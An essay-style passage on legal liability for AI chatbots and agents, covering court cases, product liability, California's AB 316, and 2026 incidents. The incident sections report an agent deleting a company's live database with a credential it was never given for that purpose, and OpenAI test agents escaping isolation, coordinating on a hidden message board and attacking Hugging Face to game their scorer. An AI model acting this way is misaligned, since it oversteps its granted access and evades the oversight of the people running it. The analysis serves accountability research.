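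Testing reviewers doesn't help when nobody reviews the system's output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. It can run in remote places without a trained reader, which is much of its appeal where radiologists are scarce. Brown and Yamoah call such software an autonomous agent, although it only classifies images and doesn't choose its own steps. A clinician who reviews the result is accountable for it, but they argue that without a reviewer, accountability becomes unclear and the patient has no recourse.

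Requiring a clinician to review every X-ray could end screening in places that have no one to do the reviews. Brown and Yamoah instead want patients to be told that software is assessing them and given an explanation they can understand, and they want a human to be able to override the result. A clinic without a radiologist might send X-rays with uncertain or disputed results to one elsewhere. But if the software misses a case of tuberculosis with high confidence and the patient has no reason to doubt the result, no one will send that X-ray for review.

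## Who is liable in law?

When an AI system's mistake costs somebody money, a court can order compensation, but only from a person or organisation that the law makes liable. Legal systems already have rules for people who use tools, companies that sell products, employers, and people who act through representatives. The rules that apply to an AI system depend partly on which of these situations its use resembles, and they affect what a claimant has to prove.

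Suppose the charity's funder pays $100 for every child who finishes the reading course. The report gave the number as 412 instead of 287, so the funder overpaid by $12,500. The funder's simplest claim is for breach of contract. If the grant agreement requires accurate reports, the funder has to prove only what the charity promised, that the report broke the promise, and how much the funder lost, regardless of who or what wrote the wrong number.

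Contract law helps less if the charity has spent the money and can't repay it, or if the person harmed never had a contract with anyone involved. The claimant then needs another legal basis, and each way of picturing the AI system suggests a different one.

| The AI as a… | Area of law | What the funder would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Negligence | The charity or its employee owed the funder care, was careless and so caused the loss |
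| Product | Product liability | The system was defective, and the defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers |
| Employee | Vicarious liability | The AI committed a legal wrong in the course of its work for the charity |
| Legal agent | Agency law | The charity authorised the AI to act for it, or made it look authorised |
| Legal person | Legal personality | The AI itself broke a legal duty |

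### The AI as a tool or a product

If the system is a tool, the natural defendant is whoever used it. The Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision about an airline's chatbot, sets out what a claimant must prove for negligent misrepresentation. For the grant report, the requirements would be:

1. The charity owed the funder a duty of care. This is likely, since it had agreed to report to the funder.
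2. The charity's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, as the 412 was.
3. The charity made the statement negligently.
4. The funder reasonably relied on it.
5. The funder lost money as a result.

The AI system's role matters most for the third requirement. In the tool version, the employee was probably negligent, because the correct number was in her own paragraph. In the partner version, the funder would have to show that a reasonably careful person would have gone back to the spreadsheet. In the agent version, she had no text to check before it went out, so the funder would have to show that it was careless to let the system file reports unattended. If the charity had tested the agent thoroughly and found it made fewer errors than the staff, the claim could fail even though the figure was false, which would be a legal counterpart of the culpability gap.

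Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. For decades, lawyers argued about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles the question for member states by treating software and AI systems as products, whether they run on a device or over the internet.

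The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, its link to the harm, or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely but the case's technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. These rules could help a patient whose cancer an AI system missed, since she cannot inspect the software.

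They would not help the funder, which is an organisation that has lost money. The directive compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. American product liability law doesn't generally cover purely financial losses either. A claimant in the funder's position would usually have to rely on contract or negligence, which may make it harder to hold the developer liable.

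Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a state is late, its older rules will generally apply in the meantime, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

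### The AI as an employee, a legal agent or a person

Employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This is called vicarious liability. If the charity's employee carelessly left a false figure in the report, the funder could claim from the charity without showing that the director had done anything wrong.

Vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI "employee", because the rule requires a wrong by the employee and a computer program has no legal duties to break. Lawmakers could extend the rule by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. Someone who copied the number from the enrolment column probably would have been, so the charity would have to pay. The extension would close the gap that negligence law leaves, but it would make the charity pay even if it had taken reasonable steps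 to prevent the mistake, such as testing its agent carefully.

"Agent" has a different meaning in law. A legal agent is somebody who acts for another person, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. The agent must normally be a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

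In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the people or organisations that deploy them. He points out that a company is bound by a contract its human agent signs in its name. If the company could escape such obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its lawyers and doctors with systems whose mistakes it would not have to pay for.

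However, treating AI systems as legal agents could also give companies a new defence. Suppose the charity had told its system to prepare reports but never to file them, and the system filed one anyway. With a human agent, the charity could argue that the agent had no authority to file. The funder could reply that the charity had made the agent look authorised by giving it access to the account, but the charity would still have an arguable defence. If the system is only an instrument, the charity has much less room for this argument. Schneier's aim of holding deployers responsible may therefore be easier to achieve by treating AI as a tool.

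A more radical idea is to make the AI system itself liable. In May 2016, a draft report for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with a duty to make good any damage they cause. The EU never adopted the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament's position was that AI systems have no legal personality.

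Companies are legal persons without being human, as Christian List emphasises in comparing AI systems with organisations. But a company can usually own money, and an AI system would have only what somebody gave it. In the American case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that the man's complaint did not justify making the owner pay personally. A developer could similarly create an "electronic person" for each agent and leave it with no money. Legal personality would help victims only if the law also required enough insurance or money to pay them.

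### Can a chatbot answer for itself?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked on Air Canada's website for a flight to Toronto. A chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied for a partial refund and didn't get it.

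Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, described this as in effect a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's, though Schneier and others have since attributed them to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

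The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not identify any test or safeguard that the airline should have used. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, which may not have used generative AI. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better chance of defending a similar claim.

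The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went into more detail about autonomy in a judgment of 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that told a user the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and two of the titles it gave them in other answers don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

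Aesthetify argued that the false answers were not its own conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously and calculated its answers from probabilities, that nobody could tell exactly what had caused the mistake, and that an outside firm had built it using only the company's accurate material. The court replied that the chatbot was just a technical means Aesthetify used to communicate with customers. The company had decided to use it and could set limits on its answers, as it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that stopped the chatbot from calling the doctors specialists.

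The judges relied on an earlier ruling about a program that assembled contracts from its users' answers. In that case too, no human decided what went into each document, but a company had chosen to offer the program. The judges accepted that the chatbot might work differently, since people had written the passages that the older program combined, but they did not think this changed who was responsible.

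Matthias's responsibility gap concerns control over what a machine does in a particular situation, but the court required control only over the system as a whole. By that standard, the charity controls its agent in the grant report case because it decides whether the agent can file without approval. The developer also has some control because it can improve the model. This test makes it hard for either to avoid liability by pointing to the system's autonomy, but it doesn't show how they should divide the cost.

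The court in Hamm allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell customers, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The decisions do not go that far. The Canadian tribunal did find carelessness, while the German court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. Neither decided that a careful company must compensate everyone its chatbot misleads.

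### Are AI summaries Google's own words?

The German ruling that attracted the most attention in June 2026 concerned the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. A regional court in Munich issued it on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for either of two related publishing companies. When people ran those searches, the overview said there were signs of dishonest practices and connected the publishers with unrelated companies.

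German courts had usually treated search engines as intermediaries. A search company had to act only after learning of an obvious violation of someone's rights, because it could not check every website and people could hardly use the internet without it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court instead treated Google as directly liable, for several reasons:

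- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, including advice on what to do about the supposed scam.
- It made claims that none of the linked websites contained.
- Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- People can use a search engine without AI summaries, so the reason for protecting search engines did not apply.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. It added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to read every source themselves.

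The court also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have nobody to sue over a false claim that took some research to disprove. They couldn't sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claim.

The ruling grants the publishers a preliminary injunction, not damages. Google must not repeat the statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law doesn't require fault for such an order. The judges did not need to decide whether Google should have to check a statement only after somebody complains, because the publishers had complained in February and Google had not checked the overview against its sources. Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

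Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an estimated error rate of 10 percent and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary. He acknowledges that most wrong summaries violate nobody's rights, and the Munich court's reasoning applies only to those that violate someone's. More realistically, Google would have to investigate complaints properly.

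Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), reached a different result. It refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitations of its fragrances. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rulings, the Berlin judges thought that users understand the AI summaries to be drawn from other people's websites and that the search company provides only the technical framework.

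Both results could be right, because the perfume company relied on trademark and competition law, while the publishers complained about damage to their reputation. But that difference doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about how an ordinary reader understands an AI summary. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Munich and Hamm, but does not mention Berlin. A decision from the Federal Court of Justice would be better evidence of where German law is heading.

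All of these systems answered questions without anyone reading the answers first. None of them needed to choose its own steps or take actions, so they were not necessarily AI agents. The decisions still give some indication of how courts might treat an agent. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it would be odd to excuse it from responsibility for a report that an AI agent files in the company's name.

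### The defence that California barred

California has barred defendants from making the argument that the tribunal saw in Air Canada's case. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

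The law expressly allows other arguments. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or organisation was at fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version might exclude all three kinds, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The final text resolves most of that concern.

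It also limits what the law achieves. If the funder sued the charity in California, the charity could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had picked the enrolment column on its own. But it could use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake. It could also blame the developer for the model's tendency to confuse columns, or the funder for failing to notice that the number of children who finished was suspiciously high.

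According to the committee's analysis, no defendant was known to have won with the barred defence, so the law is mainly a precaution. It prevents a company from treating its AI system as the responsible party, but doesn't help a claimant who can't show that any human or organisation was at fault. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, such as carelessness in a negligence claim. Matthias's gap could remain, because defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

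Once a court has excluded the AI, it must divide the fault among the people and companies involved. In 2026, Colorado adopted a rule for dividing it between developers and deployers. Such a rule can prevent either from leaving all the responsibility to the other, but someone still has to establish what each did wrong. Mock jurors also sometimes move the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

### Risky agents without intentions

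The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a more general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires someone to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. An employee who deliberately reports 412 children instead of 287 may have committed fraud. If an AI agent makes the same false report, nobody may have the necessary knowledge, and the charity could face a weaker claim.

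Ayres and Balkin argue that companies should not be able to reduce their liability by replacing people with machines that have no intentions. They would judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether the behaviour was reasonable or how much risk it created. The people and companies that design, offer and use an AI system would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the system itself would not be liable.

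Their proposal would be especially useful when people give an AI system a vague goal, which made cheating much more common in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. If the charity's employee asked an agent to make the results look as strong as possible, the funder might be unable to prove that she wanted a false figure. Under an objective standard, the funder would instead have to show that a reasonable person would have seen the risk in that instruction and taken precautions.

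Ayres and Balkin apply the same idea to defamation, the law on statements that damage a person's reputation. American law protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop them from discussing public affairs. An AI system can't fear a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin compare its false statements to injuries from a badly designed product. The Munich court reasoned similarly. It gave little weight to free speech because, in its view, an AI system's "opinion" came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction.

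The comparison may be too simple, because the people who run AI systems can fear lawsuits. A search company might stop summarising accurate reports about a corrupt official because it can't be sure that every detail is right. An objective standard would have to be one that companies can meet by taking reasonable precautions, without refusing to discuss anything controversial.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the problems that arise when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), which economists call principal-agent problems. The agent may know more than the principal, have discretion over how to do the work, and pursue different goals. Kolt uses this framework, along with agency law, to explain what can go wrong with AI agents, and his analysis does not require the AI to be a legal agent.

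Kolt argues that the usual ways of managing human agents, such as rewards and monitoring, may work poorly for AI agents, because their decisions can be hard to interpret and they can act too fast for monitoring to be practical. He therefore calls for new technical and legal systems that would make AI agents' activities visible, assign liability for them, and ensure that the agents serve more than their users' interests. His work is more useful for identifying what the charity has lost by replacing a person than for determining how much the developer should pay when something goes wrong.

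*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. The proposal borrows from medieval English law on animals.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot for business owners | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
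| **Higher risk** | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The scheme's example of a Pomeranian is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told businesses that they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city would be responsible for correcting such advice and compensating anyone harmed by it. The charity's agent would also be a Pomeranian, even though it is much more autonomous than the chatbot. Like the EU AI Act, the scheme gives more weight to the danger of a use than to the system's role. Its main addition is the question of whether there is an owner to sue.

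### Should developers pay more often?

Some lawyers think current rules let AI developers avoid paying for the harm their systems cause. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argues that important gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of models. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave.

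In the grant report example, the funder could win a negligence claim against the developer only if it showed that the developer owed it a duty of care, even though the two had never dealt with each other. It would also have to prove that the developer had been careless in building or testing the model, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. The charity may know more about what happened, but its contract with the developer might limit what it can recover, and a small charity has little power to negotiate the terms.

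The claims that have succeeded so far were against whoever offered the system to the public. An outside firm built Aesthetify's chatbot, but the consumer association sued only Aesthetify. Google was liable for a system it had developed itself, so that case doesn't show what would happen if another company had supplied the model. Developers can also be sued. DLA Piper notes that people in the United States have sued AI companies over alleged harm to mental health, mainly under product liability law, and over defamation. As of June 2026, it knew of no American decision like the Canadian and German ones.

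One remedy would be strict liability for developers. The usual objection is that they would have to pay for harm they could not have prevented. In the grant report example, the developer could not have known that 412 was wrong, but it might have been able to reduce how often its model makes such mistakes.

Suppose charities use a model to write a million reports a year. One report in a hundred contains a false figure, which costs a funder $500 on average, so the expected loss is $5 per report. The developer could halve the error rate by spending $100,000 a year, or 10 cents per report. A charity could check the figures in each report for $2 of staff time and catch 90 percent of the remaining errors.

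| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Only the developer | $0.10 | $2.50 | $2.60 |
| Only the charities | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Both | $2.10 | $0.25 | $2.35 |

The total is lowest if both take precautions. But if the law always makes the developer pay, a charity can save $2 by not checking. If it always makes the charity pay, the developer has less reason to improve the model, unless customers notice its errors and choose a more accurate one. Negligence law could encourage both to take precautions, but only if a funder can find out that the developer failed to make an affordable improvement.

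A compromise would make the developer strictly liable to the funder but let the developer recover the money from a charity that skipped a reasonable check. The charity would then have a reason to check, and the developer would pay for the errors that got past careful users. The developer could estimate the total cost of such errors and include it in its price, without having to foresee any particular one. The funder would also depend less on whether the charity had money left.

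This would work less well for other kinds of AI. The price of a commercial model can cover a predictable number of small losses, but perhaps not one enormous loss. Someone who releases a model for free has no price to raise, and can't correct copies that thousands of people have changed. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In the Harvard researchers' scheme, a developer could still be liable for deliberately releasing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

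Strict liability could also make useful services disappear. Schneier expects that many current uses of AI agents might not be commercially viable if companies had to pay for the agents' mistakes. It makes sense to drop a service whose harms exceed its benefits, but a beneficial service could also become unprofitable, because the company must compensate the people its software harms and may earn very little from those it helps. Software that screens X-rays in places without radiologists could find many more cases of tuberculosis than it misses and still be too expensive to offer if the developer has to insure against every missed case.

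When one of the systems that the Harvard researchers call wolves causes harm, there may be no company to sue, or none with enough money. A public fund could compensate the victims, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless they had to pay into it before anything went wrong, and pay more for riskier systems.

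## What happened when agents did things no one had asked for?

The charity's agent reported the wrong number, but it was doing the job the employee had given it. In two incidents in 2026, agents caused harm by doing things nobody had asked for. One agent deleted a small company's database in April. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

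PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In late April it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent took about nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

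PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption in a post that received more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS and Railway say the data has since been restored.

PocketOS had set the agent a routine task that did not include deleting anything. It is harder to say who granted the access, because PocketOS had left a credential where the agent could find it and Railway had given that credential more power than PocketOS realised. Crane says in his post, which Readwise reproduces, that PocketOS created the credential to manage internet domains and would never have stored it if the company had known that it could also delete live data.

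Some people thought the customer was at fault. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway user, sungkhum, asked whether the company would change its system. Someone replied that users should be fine if they didn't leave such a key "in a random file like this guy did". That is sensible advice, but it doesn't excuse a cloud provider for letting one command erase both a database and its backups.

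Nobody could have intervened in nine seconds, so any safeguard had to be in place beforehand. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. Cursor's product, or PocketOS's settings for it, could have required approval for the command. Anthropic could have trained its model to stop and ask about the credential problem. Railway already had a suitable safeguard for people who deleted a volume through its website, who had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

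Crane blamed both Cursor, which was running Claude, and Railway's infrastructure, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway then recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. The company is also making it easier to limit what each credential can do, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, a summary of Railway's own account.

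The published accounts contain much less about how Cursor and Anthropic responded. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as alleged developers of the system. It lists PocketOS as both a deployer and a victim. Railway neither developed nor deployed the agent, but the design of Railway's service determined whether anyone could undo the mistake.

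When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to take details of the incident "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot. Even an accurate confession would not have restored the data or compensated the car rental companies.

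### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran several of its models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

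OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most were not involved. The agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. Nobody could have read them all as they arrived, but an alert that the agents were communicating at all would have been enough to stop the test.

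Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early reports said. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had found a way to cheat, but their reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to detect it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

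The goal OpenAI set therefore contributed to the incident, even though it did not include attacking anyone outside the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI lists the lack of a "safe exit" from such tasks among the causes. An agent that could report a task as impossible, and get credit if it was right, would have had less reason to cheat.

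The investigation was unusually detailed, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how careful OpenAI was.

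OpenAI's own account adds detail about who could have prevented the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of that finding, and OpenAI restarted the tests after making repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

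The accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that this led it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If OpenAI's published version is right, its monitoring did work, but only eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

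| | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | PocketOS, which assigned a routine task | OpenAI, which told the agents to exploit test software |
| Who granted the access? | PocketOS stored the credential, and Railway let it delete live data | Nobody granted it, but OpenAI built the test environment and reduced the safeguards |
| Who could have stopped it? | All four companies, by adding safeguards beforehand | OpenAI, which saw signs of trouble in late May |
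| Who answered for it? | Mainly Railway, which recovered the data and changed its product | OpenAI, which published its findings and now faces a lawsuit |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident came from OpenAI's own test, whereas a warning shot normally comes from someone else. The company also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and announced stricter isolation and more automated monitoring of its agents.

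### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment it had not secured. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that number does not show how serious the other cases were.

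California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, a danger or obstruction that affects the community. It wants the court to impose penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

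That reply has some support. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This may be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it could also weaken OpenAI's defence, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. Foreseeability could be important if the case goes to trial, because California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy still lets defendants argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

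The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry. On 30 September, an official said the agency would demand information and testimony from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. METR will face the same demands, although its role at OpenAI was to investigate.

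The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already argued that companies should answer for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson wants to use existing law before Congress passes new laws. His remarks indicate how the FTC may approach such cases, but they do not bind a court.

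Ferguson's position that a company must answer for its agents is easiest to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI developed the models, ran them and gave them their tasks. At PocketOS, different companies did these things, so his position does not settle which of them should answer for the agent. Ferguson has also opposed holding a developer liable just because customers could misuse its product. In 2024 he objected to the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. As Brinsa explains, Ferguson thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law.

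### Can an agent commit a computer crime?

If an OpenAI employee had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged that person with hacking. It is much less clear that they can charge anyone for what the agents did. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins likewise says that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

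Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had intended its agents to attack only the software in the test.

The agents' reasoning text contains the evidence of knowledge that a prosecutor would usually look for. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". But the agent isn't a person whom a court can convict, and its text doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew. Evidence that staff had ignored earlier warnings might show that they were reckless, but not that they intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

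California's suit avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The state accuses the company of knowingly running dangerous tests without adequate safeguards, and its case does not depend on whether anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge AI systems by objective standards would also help with civil claims. But criminal punishment usually requires a guilty state of mind, and there are good reasons to keep that requirement.

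### Is "rogue" the right word?

News coverage of both incidents described the agents as "rogue". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) used the word in its headline, and 6abc used it for the agent at PocketOS. The California complaint objects to "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Ferguson has promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and Brinsa argues that "rogue" is becoming an alibi for companies.

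They are right that saying "the AI went rogue" can draw attention away from the people who gave a system its access. The phrase leaves out that PocketOS had stored a powerful credential, or that OpenAI had restarted its tests after signs of trouble. Other vague language can have the same effect. OpenAI's president said the attack was "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which leaves out that OpenAI ran the test.

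But the word can also be accurate. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Many of the agents at Hugging Face generated text recognising that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. According to Brinsa, Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That describes both incidents poorly. Ordinary tools such as hammers don't do anything comparable, so calling these systems tools could also mislead people about the precautions the systems need.

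Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people were ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack, which it calls the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such a hack. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) OpenAI failed to secure its test, and better security would help, but developers also need to find out why their models keep pursuing a goal by forbidden means. METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Such an investigation would take the agents' conduct seriously while tracing it to the developer's decisions.

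The word "rogue" also covers two problems that need different remedies. The agent at PocketOS exceeded its instructions but not its access, since the credential it found allowed it to delete the volume. A narrower credential would have prevented the deletion however the agent behaved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded both their instructions and the access OpenAI had meant to give them, so narrower permissions would have helped only if OpenAI could enforce them against agents looking for ways around them.

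Banks have long used a similar phrase, "rogue trader", for someone who loses a fortune in unauthorised deals. The description may be accurate, but regulators still ask why the bank's controls let the trader make them. A headline about PocketOS could likewise have said that an agent broke its rules and deleted a database with a key its owner had left unsecured.

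## Who gets credit for work made with AI?

Suppose the charity's report had given the right figure and persuaded the funder to renew the grant. The employee would deserve more praise in the tool version, where she wrote the text and the model only shortened a paragraph, than in the agent version, where she asked for a report by Friday. Journals, copyright and patent offices, and mathematicians have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author or inventor, and whether an AI system can be one.

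### Why journals insist on human authors

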